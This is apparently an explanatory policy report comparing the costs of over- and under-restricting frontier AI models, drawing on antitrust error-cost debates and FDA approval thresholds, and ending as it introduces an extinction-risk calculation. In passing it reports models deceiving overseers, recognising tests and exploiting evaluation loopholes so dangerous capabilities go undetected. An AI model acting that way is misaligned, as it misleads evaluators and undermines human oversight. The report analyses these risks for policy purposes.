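# Weighing wrongful intervention against wrongful inaction in frontier AI safety rules

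## The two errors and the rules in which they occur

A frontier AI safety rule is a requirement, in law or in a company's own commitments, meant to keep the most capable AI models from causing very large harm. Such a rule can produce two kinds of error. The first, wrongful intervention, is stopping or burdening a model that would have done no serious damage, which deprives people of its benefits. The second, wrongful inaction, is leaving alone a model that then does grave harm or helps somebody else do it. Nearly every drafting choice, from the rule's coverage to its expiry date, affects the likelihood of both errors. Lawyers and economists have compared such errors for decades, most thoroughly in antitrust law, where the American jurist Frank Easterbrook argued that wrongful intervention is usually worse.

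### The models and the dangers

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These are foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and users can apply to a wide range of tasks, from writing code to answering questions about virology. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They chose "could" over "does" because many of the precautions they propose apply before anybody knows whether a given model is dangerous. A rule with this coverage will therefore catch some safe models along with the dangerous ones. They exclude narrow systems, such as a program that only searches for toxic compounds, and concede that their definition is too imprecise for a statute. As a first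 approximation, they suggest looking at models trained with a very large amount of computing power.

The rules mostly concern catastrophic risk, the chance of very large harm, such as mass death, that may be impossible to undo. One such risk is that a model could let somebody without training make a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices, which is a much weaker result than finding such help. The report also cautions that practical barriers to producing such weapons leave much doubt about how far the real-world risk has risen. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy highlights this caution in its post *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

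There is more evidence from actual use for cyberattacks. AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations, though this is some way short of bringing down a power grid. Loss of control means that an AI system starts to act outside human control, for instance by deceiving the people who oversee it. Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction rather than misuse because it doesn't require a user with bad intentions.

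### Kinds of rule

The mildest kind of rule is a duty to disclose. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. Disclosure lets outsiders see what a developer is doing, but by itself it does not keep a dangerous model off the market.

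Other rules require safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or extra training that makes a model more likely to refuse them. Anderljung and colleagues want the assessed risk to determine whether a model is released without restrictions, released with safeguards, or not released at all. They think release with safeguards is right in many cases.

Licensing, or approval before release, is stricter still, because a developer cannot release a model until an authority agrees. The United States has an ambiguous version. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and it expressly disclaims any mandatory licence. Within weeks, however, the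 government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In July it cleared the model for broad launch, which the Center for American Progress, another think tank, reads as government approval in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, uses the word "licensing", although the framework's text was still unpublished at the time. For counting errors, the legal label matters less than whether a developer actually holds a model back until the government agrees.

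Finally, a government can order a developer to withdraw a model already on the market. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer to comply. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) sort policy tools in *Mapping AI Policy* by whether they prevent harm or respond to it. Preventive rules are more valuable when harm is hard to reverse, but they require someone to predict the harm and may restrict too much. Responsive rules let society learn from what actually happens, but some people are harmed first. The choice of tool therefore makes either wrongful intervention or wrongful inaction more likely. The legal scholar Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that risk regulation itself favours adoption.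 It typically assumes that people will adopt a technology and tries to fix it, and seldom considers whether they would be better off without it.

### The two errors and their labels

Set the true state of the model against the decision, and there are four possible outcomes.

| | Restrict | Allow |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is safe** | Wrongful intervention (Type I error, false positive) | Correct: people get the benefits |
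| **Model is dangerous** | Correct: the restriction prevents or reduces the harm | Wrongful inaction (Type II error, false negative) |

"Safe" here means acceptably safe, since no model is free of all risk. Wrongful intervention is restricting a model or activity that would have been safe. Wrongful inaction is leaving unrestricted a model or activity that should have been restricted. Both errors depend on whether the model or activity is restricted, not on whether the regulator acts. Under a licensing regime, an agency can commit wrongful intervention by leaving an application unanswered, because this keeps a safe model off the market.

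The meaning of "Type I" and "Type II" depends on the null hypothesis, the assumption a statistical test starts from. A Type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and a Type II error is failing to reject one that is false. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) takes a harmless status quo as its null hypothesis, so a Type I error is a mistaken red light and a Type II error is a mistaken green light, as in the table. Drug regulators often start from the assumption that a drug does not work, so their Type I error is approving a useless drug and their Type II error is rejecting a good one. Someone who copies "keep Type I errors rare" from a drug-approval handbook into an AI rule would therefore be guarding against wrongful intervention, when the handbook meant to guard against wrongful approval. The rest of this report uses the plain names,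 and "Type I" or "false positive", where either appears, always means wrongful intervention.

### Errors in the rule and errors in the case

Either error can occur when a legislature adopts a rule or when an official applies it to one model. If a legislature requires a licence for a class of models none of which is dangerous, the rule itself is a wrongful intervention, and the error repeats with every new model until the legislature amends the law. If the rule's coverage is so narrow that dangerous models fall outside it, the rule commits wrongful inaction, and the agency cannot correct this by applying the rule well. A rule can also make both errors at once. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early may entrench ineffective interventions, and an ineffective intervention burdens safe models without stopping dangerous ones.

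Case errors occur even under good rules, as when an agency misreads a test result or a test misses a capability. Any rule that decides many cases will get some wrong, so one bad decision does not show that the rule was a mistake. This is less reassuring when the risk is catastrophic, because a single missed case may cause irreversible harm.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 involves both levels, the case and the rule. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process, but objects to this use of the power. It says the evidence was a narrow way around the model's safeguards that turned up minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. If that is right, the order was a case error. Anthropic also objects to the rule, arguing that the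 same standard would halt essentially all new frontier releases if applied across the industry. Its statement gives only one side of the dispute, since Anthropic is an interested party and, by its account, the government's letter gave no details of the concern. The lifting of the controls does not prove that they were wrong, because Anthropic had tightened its safeguards in the meantime.

A regulator that correctly judges a model dangerous can still restrict it too much or too little. It may order a worldwide withdrawal where a better filter would have been enough, or ask for a filter where only withdrawal would do. The first error is a form of wrongful intervention and the second a form of wrongful inaction, even though the model is in the "dangerous" row both times. The table does not show either error because it has a single column for "restrict".

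### The sum to minimise

The aim is to choose the rule with the lowest expected total cost, which is the sum of the error cost of wrongful intervention, the error cost of wrongful inaction, and the decision cost. An error cost is the loss an error causes multiplied by the probability of making it. The decision cost is the cost of gathering evidence, deciding and complying, whether or not the decision is right.

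**Expected total cost = (probability of wrongful intervention × its loss) + (probability of wrongful inaction × its loss) + decision cost**

Each item should be counted only once. The weeks that every model spends waiting for a routine review belong under decision cost, because the wait is the same for safe and dangerous models. If the agency then refuses a safe model, the further loss belongs in the first term. A disclosure duty mostly adds to the third term.

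Kaivanto argues that nobody can fill in the first term before naming the intervention, because a mistaken ban causes a different loss from a mistaken filter. He also argues that general-purpose models have too wide a range of uses for anyone to credibly estimate the loss from a misclassification. Kaminski adds a more political worry, that risk regulation deals poorly with harms that are hard to quantify and can present policy choices as technical ones. These objections seriously weaken any claim to have computed the answer, but they matter much less when the sum is used as a checklist. No estimate is needed to see that someone who opposes a rule because it will slow research, but doesn't say what follows if a dangerous model gets through, has left out a term.

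### Why lowering one error usually raises the other

Anthropic's safeguards are a small-scale example. They include a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests that look like hacking attempts. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set the classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless. With a wider safety margin, the classifier misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. After the June order, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier, which mistakenly flagged more routine coding and debugging work. These errors concern requests rather than whole models, but a regulator using a cut-off score faces the same trade-off.

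The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a test scores models for danger. Safe models average 50 points and dangerous ones 60, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. One model in ten is dangerous (the base rate). The regulator restricts every model that scores above a cut-off. Restricting a safe model costs $100 million, and allowing a dangerous one costs $2 billion.

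| Test and cut-off | Safe models restricted, per 100 safe | Dangerous models allowed, per 100 dangerous | Expected error cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current test, 60 | 16 | 50 | $114 million |
| Current test, 55 | 31 | 31 | $90 million |
| Current test, 50 | 50 | 16 | $77 million |
| Better test, 60 | 16 | 16 | $46 million |

In the first row, the chance of wrongful intervention is 0.9 × 0.16, so at $100 million per error the expected loss is about $14 million. The chance of wrongful inaction is 0.1 × 0.5, so at $2 billion per error the expected loss is $100 million. Moving the cut-off down the first three rows means fewer missed dangers but more wrongly restricted models. That tradeoff is worthwhile with these losses, but would not be with some others.

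In the last row, a better test gives dangerous models an average score of 70, so their scores overlap less with those of safe models. The regulator can then miss as few dangerous models as under the strictest current setting while restricting far fewer safe ones. This saves about $31 million per model compared with that setting, so the better test is worth using if it adds less than that to the decision cost. Kaivanto measures the quality of evidence as the gap between the two averages divided by the spread. Here the better test widens the gap from one standard deviation to two. If the gap were zero, the test would provide no information, and the regulator could rely only on the base rate and the losses.

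Evidence can also get worse. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If dangerous models in the example came to average 55 on the current test and the regulator kept the cut-off at 60, it would miss 69 in every 100 of them instead of 50, while restricting as many safe models as before.

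## Testing the antitrust presumption before borrowing it

Where to set a cut-off depends on which error does more harm. American antitrust law, which deals with monopolies and cartels, presumes that conduct should be permitted in doubtful cases. Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor in Chicago, made the best-known argument for this presumption in 1984. His argument is relevant to frontier AI because regulators there also have to judge new things that they poorly understand. But it rests on premises about markets and courts, any of which could hold for ordinary products such as mattresses and still be false for AI models.

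### Easterbrook's argument

Easterbrook (1984), in *The Limits of Antitrust*, starts from how little a court knows. Firms try dozens of practices. Most fail, and those that survive often work for reasons the firms cannot explain. A successful practice also hurts rivals, who sue. The judge then sees an injured competitor and a defendant without a good explanation, and bans the practice because a ban looks harmless. Easterbrook thinks courts outlawed many useful arrangements this way. In one case, about thirty mattress makers divided sales territories for their shared Sealy brand. Hundreds of other firms competed with them, so in his view the agreement could not have hurt buyers. The Supreme Court still held it unlawful.

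Easterbrook argues that monopoly tends to correct itself. A monopolist's high prices attract new firms, which bring prices down, so if a court wrongly permits a monopolistic practice, the loss shrinks over time. He concedes that this may take a long while, and he sees speeding it up as the central purpose of antitrust law.

A wrongful condemnation has no such cure. It becomes a precedent, so every other firm that uses the practice risks penalties, whatever the practice's merits. The ban also gains supporters, including businesses that would lose from the competition. Once a practice is illegal, a firm in court will usually deny having used it instead of explaining why it is useful, so judges seldom get a reason to reconsider the ban.

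Easterbrook argues that the size of the losses supports the same conclusion. A practice that lowers costs saves money on every unit a firm makes. A monopoly harms the economy as a whole only through the units that people no longer buy, because economists treat the higher price on the rest as a transfer from buyers to the seller. Even a small saving per unit can therefore outweigh the harm from a substantial price rise.

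His last argument, from the base rate, is that most cooperation between firms is beneficial, so most of the practices that even a fairly accurate court condemns will be good ones. He supposes that 5 percent of tying arrangements, in which a buyer must take one product to get another, are harmful, and that courts err 10 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 arrangements, courts would then wrongly condemn 95 of the 950 good ones and rightly condemn 45 of the 50 harmful ones, or about two mistakes for each success. This is a good reason for caution, but it settles the matter only if permitting a harmful arrangement does about as much damage as condemning a good one. If it does more than about 2.1 times as much, condemning those 140 arrangements is still better than permitting all 1,000.

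Easterbrook's presumption was conditional from the start. He wanted to keep the flat ban on "naked" cartels, in which competitors agree on prices without combining any production, because they reduce output and give nothing in return. He wrote that rules for mostly harmful practices and rules for mostly beneficial ones should have the same structure but opposite slants. He also wanted courts to ask first whether a firm had market power, the ability to raise prices without losing too many sales. He argued that if it didn't, rivals would end a bad practice faster than any court could.

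### The method is older than the presumption

The sum of error costs and decision costs predates Easterbrook. As the legal scholar Baker recounts in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, Richard Posner used it in the 1970s. Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick then brought it into mainstream antitrust in 1979, using it to compare rules against predatory pricing, the practice of setting very low prices to drive out rivals. A court in such a case has to predict a market's long-run state from a firm's short-run behaviour, and will sometimes be wrong. Joskow and Klevorick concluded that no single rule would be best for all markets.

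Manne, in *Error Costs in Digital Markets*, credits Easterbrook with extending the method to all of antitrust, and with first arguing that antitrust errs more towards wrongful condemnation and that those errors cost more. The presumption is thus an addition to the method, and a person can keep the method without it. Lambert, another legal scholar, thinks antitrust policy should still minimise the sum of error and decision costs, but questions whether false convictions are systematically worse than false acquittals.

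Manne wants a stronger presumption against intervention where firms compete by innovating, because judges are more likely to misread an unfamiliar business model and a mistaken ruling can also discourage future inventions. Innovation therefore raises both the probability of wrongful intervention and the harm it does. In *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust*, Manne and Wright (2010) describe a recurring sequence in which economists first explain a new practice as a monopoly device, courts react with similar hostility, and a more favorable explanation emerges later.

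Novelty makes a court more likely to misread a practice, but the court may miss an unfamiliar harm as easily as a benefit. To justify a presumption of permission, Manne also needs the claim that courts mostly err towards suspicion. A fair amount of antitrust history supports that claim, but the history is about antitrust courts, and the claim might not hold for other decision-makers.

### The dispute among antitrust scholars

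Baker accepts that new competitors can erode a monopoly when entry is easy, but he denies that they do so often and quickly enough to make wrongful permission the less harmful error. He points out that most of the fallen firms cited by defenders of the presumption, such as General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox, dominated their markets for decades. Dominant firms can also obstruct new competitors. Microsoft protected its Windows monopoly by shutting out new browser and programming technologies, and Devlin and Jacobs, in *Antitrust Error*, note that years after the courts stepped in, no effective challenger had emerged.

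In *Easterbrook on Errors*, McChesney (2010) argues that markets correct cartels as well as monopolies. Cartel members face a prisoner's dilemma in which they do best jointly by keeping prices high, but each does better individually by cheating, so cartels tend to fall apart. Baker's evidence makes this hard to rely on. He cites a study of 81 international cartels convicted since 1990, which lasted more than eight years on average. Antitrust enforcement ended four fifths of them. Convicted cartels may be unrepresentative, since those that collapse early are harder to catch, but Baker also cites work that generally supports inferring cartel duration from such samples.

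Whether bad precedents last is just as contested. Baker observes that the Supreme Court overruled a 1967 decision against territorial limits on dealers after only ten years, and that lower courts had been working around it before then. Wright and Mungan (2021), in *The Easterbrook Theorem*, answer with resale price maintenance, in which a manufacturer sets a minimum retail price. The Court banned the practice in 1911 and did not overturn that ban until 2007. Devlin and Jacobs argue, however, that the ban was easy to get around, because from 1919 a manufacturer could stop supplying shops that gave discounts.

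Devlin and Jacobs also question how much harm a ban does. A firm that cannot use the best method will use the next best, so society loses only the difference between them, which may be small. And even if each wrongful condemnation is more harmful than each wrongful acquittal, courts might wrongly acquit ten times for every wrongful condemnation, and the acquittals could then do more harm in total.

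Wright and Mungan argue that the critics use the wrong standard, because markets need not correct themselves perfectly, only better than legal institutions do. They add that a mistaken precedent chills the same conduct in every market, while a mistaken acquittal usually affects one firm or one market. They also point out that people who say courts soon repair bad precedents complain that the Supreme Court has let supposedly bad pro-defendant precedents stand for decades. The point is fair, but it also means that a wrongly lenient precedent can permit harmful conduct for decades.

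Nobody has good figures for how often each error occurs. *Easterbrook on False Positives* (Wright 2007) notes the frequent complaint that people who worry about false positives exaggerate their number and impact. False positives are hard to count because they include things that firms never tried for fear of being sued. Wright and Mungan infer that harmful vertical arrangements, such as those between a manufacturer and its retailers, must be rare, since economists have found little evidence of them. Baker replies that they may be rare because the law deters them. He describes a study of more than 1,000 categories of consumer products after the 2007 decision. Where prices changed, they were usually higher, and sales lower, in the fifteen states most likely to apply the new lenient standard than in the nine most likely to keep the ban. Wright disputes how much the study proves, but it suggests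 that the ban, which economists had widely dismissed as a mistake, was preventing some harm.

Hovenkamp (2022) makes a more sweeping objection in *Antitrust Error Costs*. He argues that the presumption depends on models in which competition nearly always prevails, and that economists who study industries were already abandoning such models when Easterbrook wrote. He also says that the framework survives today mainly because it is profitable for firms with high margins. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether the premises are correct. Manne, responding to an earlier paper by Hovenkamp and Fiona Scott Morton, says that evidence against the presumption is as hard to find as evidence for it, and that this lack of knowledge is a reason to keep it. He claims too much, because not knowing which error is worse is no reason to lean in either direction.

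To illustrate what the dispute depends on, suppose a wrongly permitted monopoly costs $100 million in its first year, and competition then removes a fixed share of the remaining loss each year. A wrongly banned practice costs $100 million every year until a court lifts the ban, and the court is equally likely to lift it in each year that the ban remains. The totals ignore interest.

| Assumptions | Monopoly wrongly permitted | Practice wrongly banned |
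|---|---|---|
| Competition removes 20% of the loss a year; 5% chance a year that the ban ends | $500 million | $2 billion |
| Both rates are 10% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Both rates are 10%, and firms recover half the lost benefit by other means | $1 billion | $500 million |
| As in the row above, but the ban applies in ten similar markets | $1 billion | $5 billion |

Easterbrook's conclusion holds in the first and last rows but fails in the rows between them. Whether it holds therefore depends largely on how quickly each error fades and how far it spreads. These facts can differ even between countries with similar laws. Devlin and Jacobs cite David Lewis, the former head of South Africa's Competition Tribunal, who argued that the idea of short-lived monopolies and self-correcting markets did not match his country's experience.

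### The premises applied to frontier AI

A monopolist's high price harms buyers, but it also attracts the competitors that will bring it down. An engineered epidemic doesn't trigger its own correction in this way. If a model that regulators wrongly left alone helps somebody start one, governments can tighten the rule afterwards, but this only protects people against the next case. Cyberattacks fall in between. Software makers can repair the flaw and victims can restore their data from backups, so part of the loss is temporary, but the death of a patient because a hospital's systems were down is permanent.

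The size of the loss also differs. In the table, a wrongly permitted monopoly causes a yearly loss that competition gradually reduces. A catastrophe does most of its damage at once, so even rapid correction comes too late to reduce it much. The amount a monopolist can take from buyers is limited because they stop buying when the price exceeds what the product is worth to them. Mass death has no such limit, and it doesn't fit Easterbrook's argument that wrongful permission affects only part of a market's output.

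Antitrust courts decide many cases, most of them small relative to the whole economy. A rule that is right on average will do reasonably well over a few hundred such cases, because no single mistake outweighs the rest. But only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and one disaster could outweigh everything the rule got right. A run of harmless releases is also weak evidence of safety when the danger is a rare event. Baker's point about deterrence applies here too, since the releases may have been harmless because the safeguards worked.

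Easterbrook treats long survival in a competitive market as good evidence that a practice is beneficial. That inference works when the people who suffer from a bad practice are customers, who can take their money elsewhere. But the victims of an epidemic need not be customers. A developer could keep its users happy for years while exposing everyone else to a risk that never affects its sales. Competition may even spread the danger. Imitators compete away a monopolist's profit, but if a firm gains by skipping slow safety tests, they have a reason to skip them too.

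Competition may still help, since business customers may prefer a developer with a good security record and rivals can sell defensive tools. It also affects how much a restriction achieves. If other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, as Anthropic argued, withdrawing one model did little to improve safety. This weakens the case for that remedy, but it doesn't make the capability less dangerous.

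Whether a mistaken release can be undone depends largely on how the developer released the model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because customers reached it through services that could be closed. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot do this, because anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. The premise that wrongful permission can be corrected is therefore much more plausible for hosted models than for models with published weights. Withdrawing a hosted model still does not retrieve instructions that a user has already saved.

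Easterbrook's account of why bad prohibitions last applies much better to AI. A company that has paid for a licence has reason to like a rule that keeps out cheaper competitors. Officials are likely to get more blame for a disaster that everyone sees than for a medicine that nobody discovered. A model that never reaches the public also produces no record of safe use, just as an outlawed business practice produces no evidence of its benefits. Ten years may be quick for the Supreme Court to correct a bad rule, but an AI rule written in 2016 would predate every model now at the frontier.

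This inertia can be avoided. The export controls on Anthropic's two models lasted eighteen days, and a legislature can add a sunset clause so that a rule lapses unless renewed. But one short-lived order shows little about how long it would take to correct a mistake in a statute or by a licensing agency.

Manne's worry about innovation also applies to AI. Restricting a general-purpose model affects everyone who would have built on it, including researchers and small firms that the regulator never hears from. His argument from poor information applies less well. Manne separates uncertainty, where people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, from ignorance, where they know neither, and places most antitrust decisions under ignorance. But antitrust judges know roughly what a bad outcome looks like, such as higher prices and worse products, while the worst outcome in AI is in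 doubt. Poor information may also lead to the opposite error in AI. Antitrust judges tended to condemn practices they did not understand, whereas a model that behaves well because it recognises a test will mislead its examiners towards approval.

Most of the premises hold for recoverable harms. If a coding assistant writes faulty software, the customer will often notice, complain, claim compensation or switch to a competitor. Such cases are numerous and mostly small, and the losses fall largely on the people who chose the product. A regulator that holds back usually loses little and learns something. Easterbrook's presumption looks about as good here as in antitrust, with the same doubts about how quickly customers and competitors react.

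The same model can write faulty code and give dangerous advice about pathogens. A single presumption for all frontier AI would therefore be too coarse, much as Devlin and Jacobs think one is too coarse to cover both mergers and price-cutting. A statute could lean towards permission where the risk is an ordinary product defect and use a different rule where the risk is help with biological weapons.

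### Earning the presumption

Anyone who wants an AI rule to lean towards permission should be able to support the premises for the specific harm the rule addresses. The table lists what would count for and against each premise.

| Premise | Supporting evidence | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker often misjudges new things as dangerous | Past restrictions that later proved needless | Tests that miss dangerous capabilities |
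| Wrongful permission corrects itself | Victims can notice the harm, leave and recover their losses | Deaths, or published weights that nobody can withdraw |
| The loss from wrongful permission is limited | Many small cases, with a known worst outcome | One event could exceed all the benefits of leniency |
| Competition reduces the harm | Customers bear the harm and punish the developer | Outsiders bear it, and rivals copy the risky conduct |
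| Wrongful restriction lasts and spreads | A broad statute with no expiry date and costly appeals | A narrow order that officials review within weeks |

Some premises matter more than others. A very large and irreversible loss can defeat the presumption even if restrictions tend to outlast the reasons for them. Conversely, a mistaken restriction may do little harm if the agency can lift it within a week, even if the agency makes such mistakes often. Drafters have some influence over the last row in particular, since a narrower rule with quick appeals reduces the harm from wrongful intervention and so weakens the case for leaning towards permission.

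When the presumption fails, one alternative is its opposite, which is to restrict whenever in doubt. The economist Talbot Page made an early case for leaning this way in a 1978 article on toxic chemicals. Chemicals and AI models can share the features that weaken Easterbrook's argument. A chemical that has spread through soil and water, for example, is hard to recover and may harm people who never bought it. A lean towards restriction may well be right for such risks. But it needs its own support, because showing that markets will not repair a catastrophe does not show how likely the catastrophe is or whether the restriction would prevent it.

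Easterbrook's arithmetic shows why the probability still matters. Suppose, again for illustration, that one model in 10,000 is capable of causing a catastrophe and that the regulator errs 10 percent of the time. It would wrongly restrict about 1,000 safe models for each dangerous one, which it would catch 90 percent of the time. Screening would be worthwhile only if a catastrophe did more than about 1,100 times as much harm as a wrongful restriction. An event that kills millions of people would easily exceed that threshold, but a serious but limited cyberattack may not, particularly if the restricted models would have done valuable work.

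Restrictions can also cause irreversible harm. If a regulator holds back a safe model that would have sped up a vaccine or helped defenders find a software flaw before attackers do, people may die who would otherwise have lived. They are outsiders too, and no market or court will compensate them. A restriction may also fail to prevent the catastrophe, for instance because it covers one developer while another publishes an equally capable model.

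## Estimating what each error would cost

To compare the two errors, a regulator has to list the losses from each and estimate their size at least roughly. Some losses are documented in invoices, but others, such as a cyberattack that a better-equipped defender would have stopped, leave no record. An estimate that omits these losses understates the harm from the error that caused them.

### Losses from wrongful intervention

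A mistaken restriction can cause six kinds of loss.

| Loss | Is it measurable? | Who bears it? | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed benefits | Partly, from sales and from the use of earlier models | Users, patients and researchers, as well as the developer | Lost income often is; deaths during the delay are not |
| Extra compliance work | Yes, from staff time and bills | The developer, then its customers | No, but it stops when the restriction ends |
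| Lost defensive uses | Poorly, since nobody sees the attacks that defenders would have stopped | Owners of vulnerable systems and the people who rely on them | Only if defenders regain access before attackers strike |
| Ground lost to less careful developers | Market shares are; the added danger hardly is | Everyone exposed to the rival's model | Slowly, if at all |
| Entrenched incumbents | Partly, from prices and the number of new firms | Small developers and their potential customers | Yes, but incumbents will defend the rule |
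| Lost credibility for later warnings | Hardly | People whom a later, correct warning would have protected | Slowly |

Delayed benefits are usually the largest loss from wrongful intervention, and their size depends on what customers can use instead. While Fable 5 was unavailable in June 2026, its customers could turn to other models, so their loss was the difference in quality plus the trouble of switching. A rule that holds back every frontier model leaves no such substitute. A regulator therefore cannot estimate the loss from a general pause by multiplying the loss from one withdrawal.

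Routine reporting is a decision cost, so the compliance item covers only the extra work that a mistaken restriction causes, such as retraining a filter that was already good enough. Fixed costs of either kind burden small firms most. A hypothetical $5 million requirement would take 0.05 percent of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 50 percent at one that earns $10 million. *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, puts preventing such "regulatory moats" first among its principles for AI rules.

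A model that finds software flaws for attackers also finds them for the software's owners, so withdrawing it takes a defensive tool away from them. An order that lets vetted defenders keep the model avoids much of this loss. Restricting a model may also send customers to less careful developers. Sales figures can show whether customers leave, but their leaving adds to the harm only if the developers they move to have weaker safeguards.

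A false alarm leads to wrongful inaction later if the regulator loses credibility and people may then ignore a correct warning. The expected harm is the drop in the chance that they act, multiplied by the harm that acting would have prevented. Nobody has good estimates of either. Still, a regulator can limit the loss of credibility by saying how unsure it is, since an unnecessary precaution is less embarrassing than a confident prediction that fails.

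### Losses from wrongful inaction

There are fewer items in this account, but some of them are much larger.

| Loss | Is it measurable? | Who bears it? | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and damage | Yes for common incidents; only through models for catastrophes | Often people who never used the AI system | Property damage often is; deaths are not |
| Loss of future options | Hardly | Everyone, including later generations | No |
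| Hurried overregulation after a disaster | Only afterwards, and then poorly | Developers and users of safe models | Yes, but perhaps only after years |

US agencies value a prevented death at about $10 million. The figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of a particular person. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Agencies can use the figure to compare deaths with lost income, though it works best for small risks spread over many people.

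The loss of future options is easy to overlook because it can occur before anyone is hurt. If a regulator wrongly allows a developer to publish a model's weights, it cannot get them back, whereas it can reverse a wrongful hold by allowing the release a year later. Publication therefore loses the regulator option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Extinction is the extreme case because it ends all later choices.

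After a disaster, a legislature may rush out a broad rule within weeks that restricts many safe models. Those restrictions are a wrongful intervention, but an earlier wrongful inaction caused them. People who mainly fear heavy regulation therefore have their own reason to want to prevent the first disaster. The size of this loss is speculative, and a disaster could also lead to a good rule that was overdue, so a regulator should count only the harm from restrictions that go beyond what a good rule would impose.

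### Weak rules that lower safety

A badly placed rule can leave people less safe than no rule. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, using a game-theoretic model of how self-interested firms respond to each other. In the model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. Each can pay to make the product safer, and the cost rises with the square of the improvement. Buyers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue.

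Suppose the firms have equal costs and split the revenue evenly. Without regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25 on the model's arbitrary scale, and the specialist raises it to 0.5. A regulator then requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.4, which is below the level the market already provides. The developer can now spend nothing on safety and rely on the specialist to comply. The specialist does the minimum, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

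Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version some weak requirement on the specialist will backfire whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. But if both firms face requirements, 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles and both earn more, because each can count on the other's investment.

The result depends on buyers paying for safety, because otherwise the developer has no safety spending to cut and the rule cannot backfire in this way. Buyers may pay almost nothing to prevent harms to outsiders, such as an epidemic, although fear of lawsuits or bad publicity could still make a developer invest in safety. The paper's model also assumes that a specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. This is plausible for errors in a medical screening tool, but much less so for knowledge of pathogens inside the underlying AI model. The paper therefore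 gives good reason not to regulate only the specialists, but little reason to reject modest safety rules in general.

### Drug approval, where both errors have data

Drug regulators face the same two errors with far better evidence. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculate how strict approval should be to minimise the expected harm from both. By convention, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tolerates a 2.5 percent chance of wrongful inaction, which here means approving a drug that does not work.

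Isakov and colleagues find that the usual significance threshold for clinical trials is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, where the best threshold is between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer, where it is between 1.2 and 1.5 percent.

The difference depends on the severity of the disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the study, scores severity from 0 to 1 by combining deaths with years lived with disability. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of a useless drug score 0.07 for every disease. Rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer therefore does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, rejecting a good drug does somewhat less harm than approving a useless one. The calculation also includes harm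 to patients during the trial and the delay for everyone waiting for the result.

Another important assumption is that half of all drugs entering such a trial work. If only one in ten did, the best standard would be stricter. The FDA has since issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which make such starting assumptions explicit (*Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, 2026).

The method needs many separate observations. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that each patient responds independently, and their ideal trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients in each of two groups, one of which gets the drug. With that many patients, chance differences largely average out, and a statistician can calculate how often a useless drug would pass. The severity score comes from records of earlier patients. No comparable data exist for an AI catastrophe. We can't compare our world with one that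 lacks the AI model, and a million harmless conversations with one model are not a million independent trials, because the same hidden flaw could be present in all of them.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also run the method in reverse, which carries over better to AI. They calculate how severe a disease would have to be for the 2.5 percent standard to be right. The answer is a severity score of 0.02 to 0.04, at or below that of the mildest of the 25 leading causes of death they examine. An AI regulator could likewise calculate how large a loss would justify a proposed rule. People who disagree about the true loss may still agree that the calculated figure is absurd.

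### Attempts to price extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones tries to weigh the benefits and risks of AI in one calculation. He supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The highest acceptable risk is the one at which expected welfare is the same with AI as without it. The table gives this limit under different assumptions.

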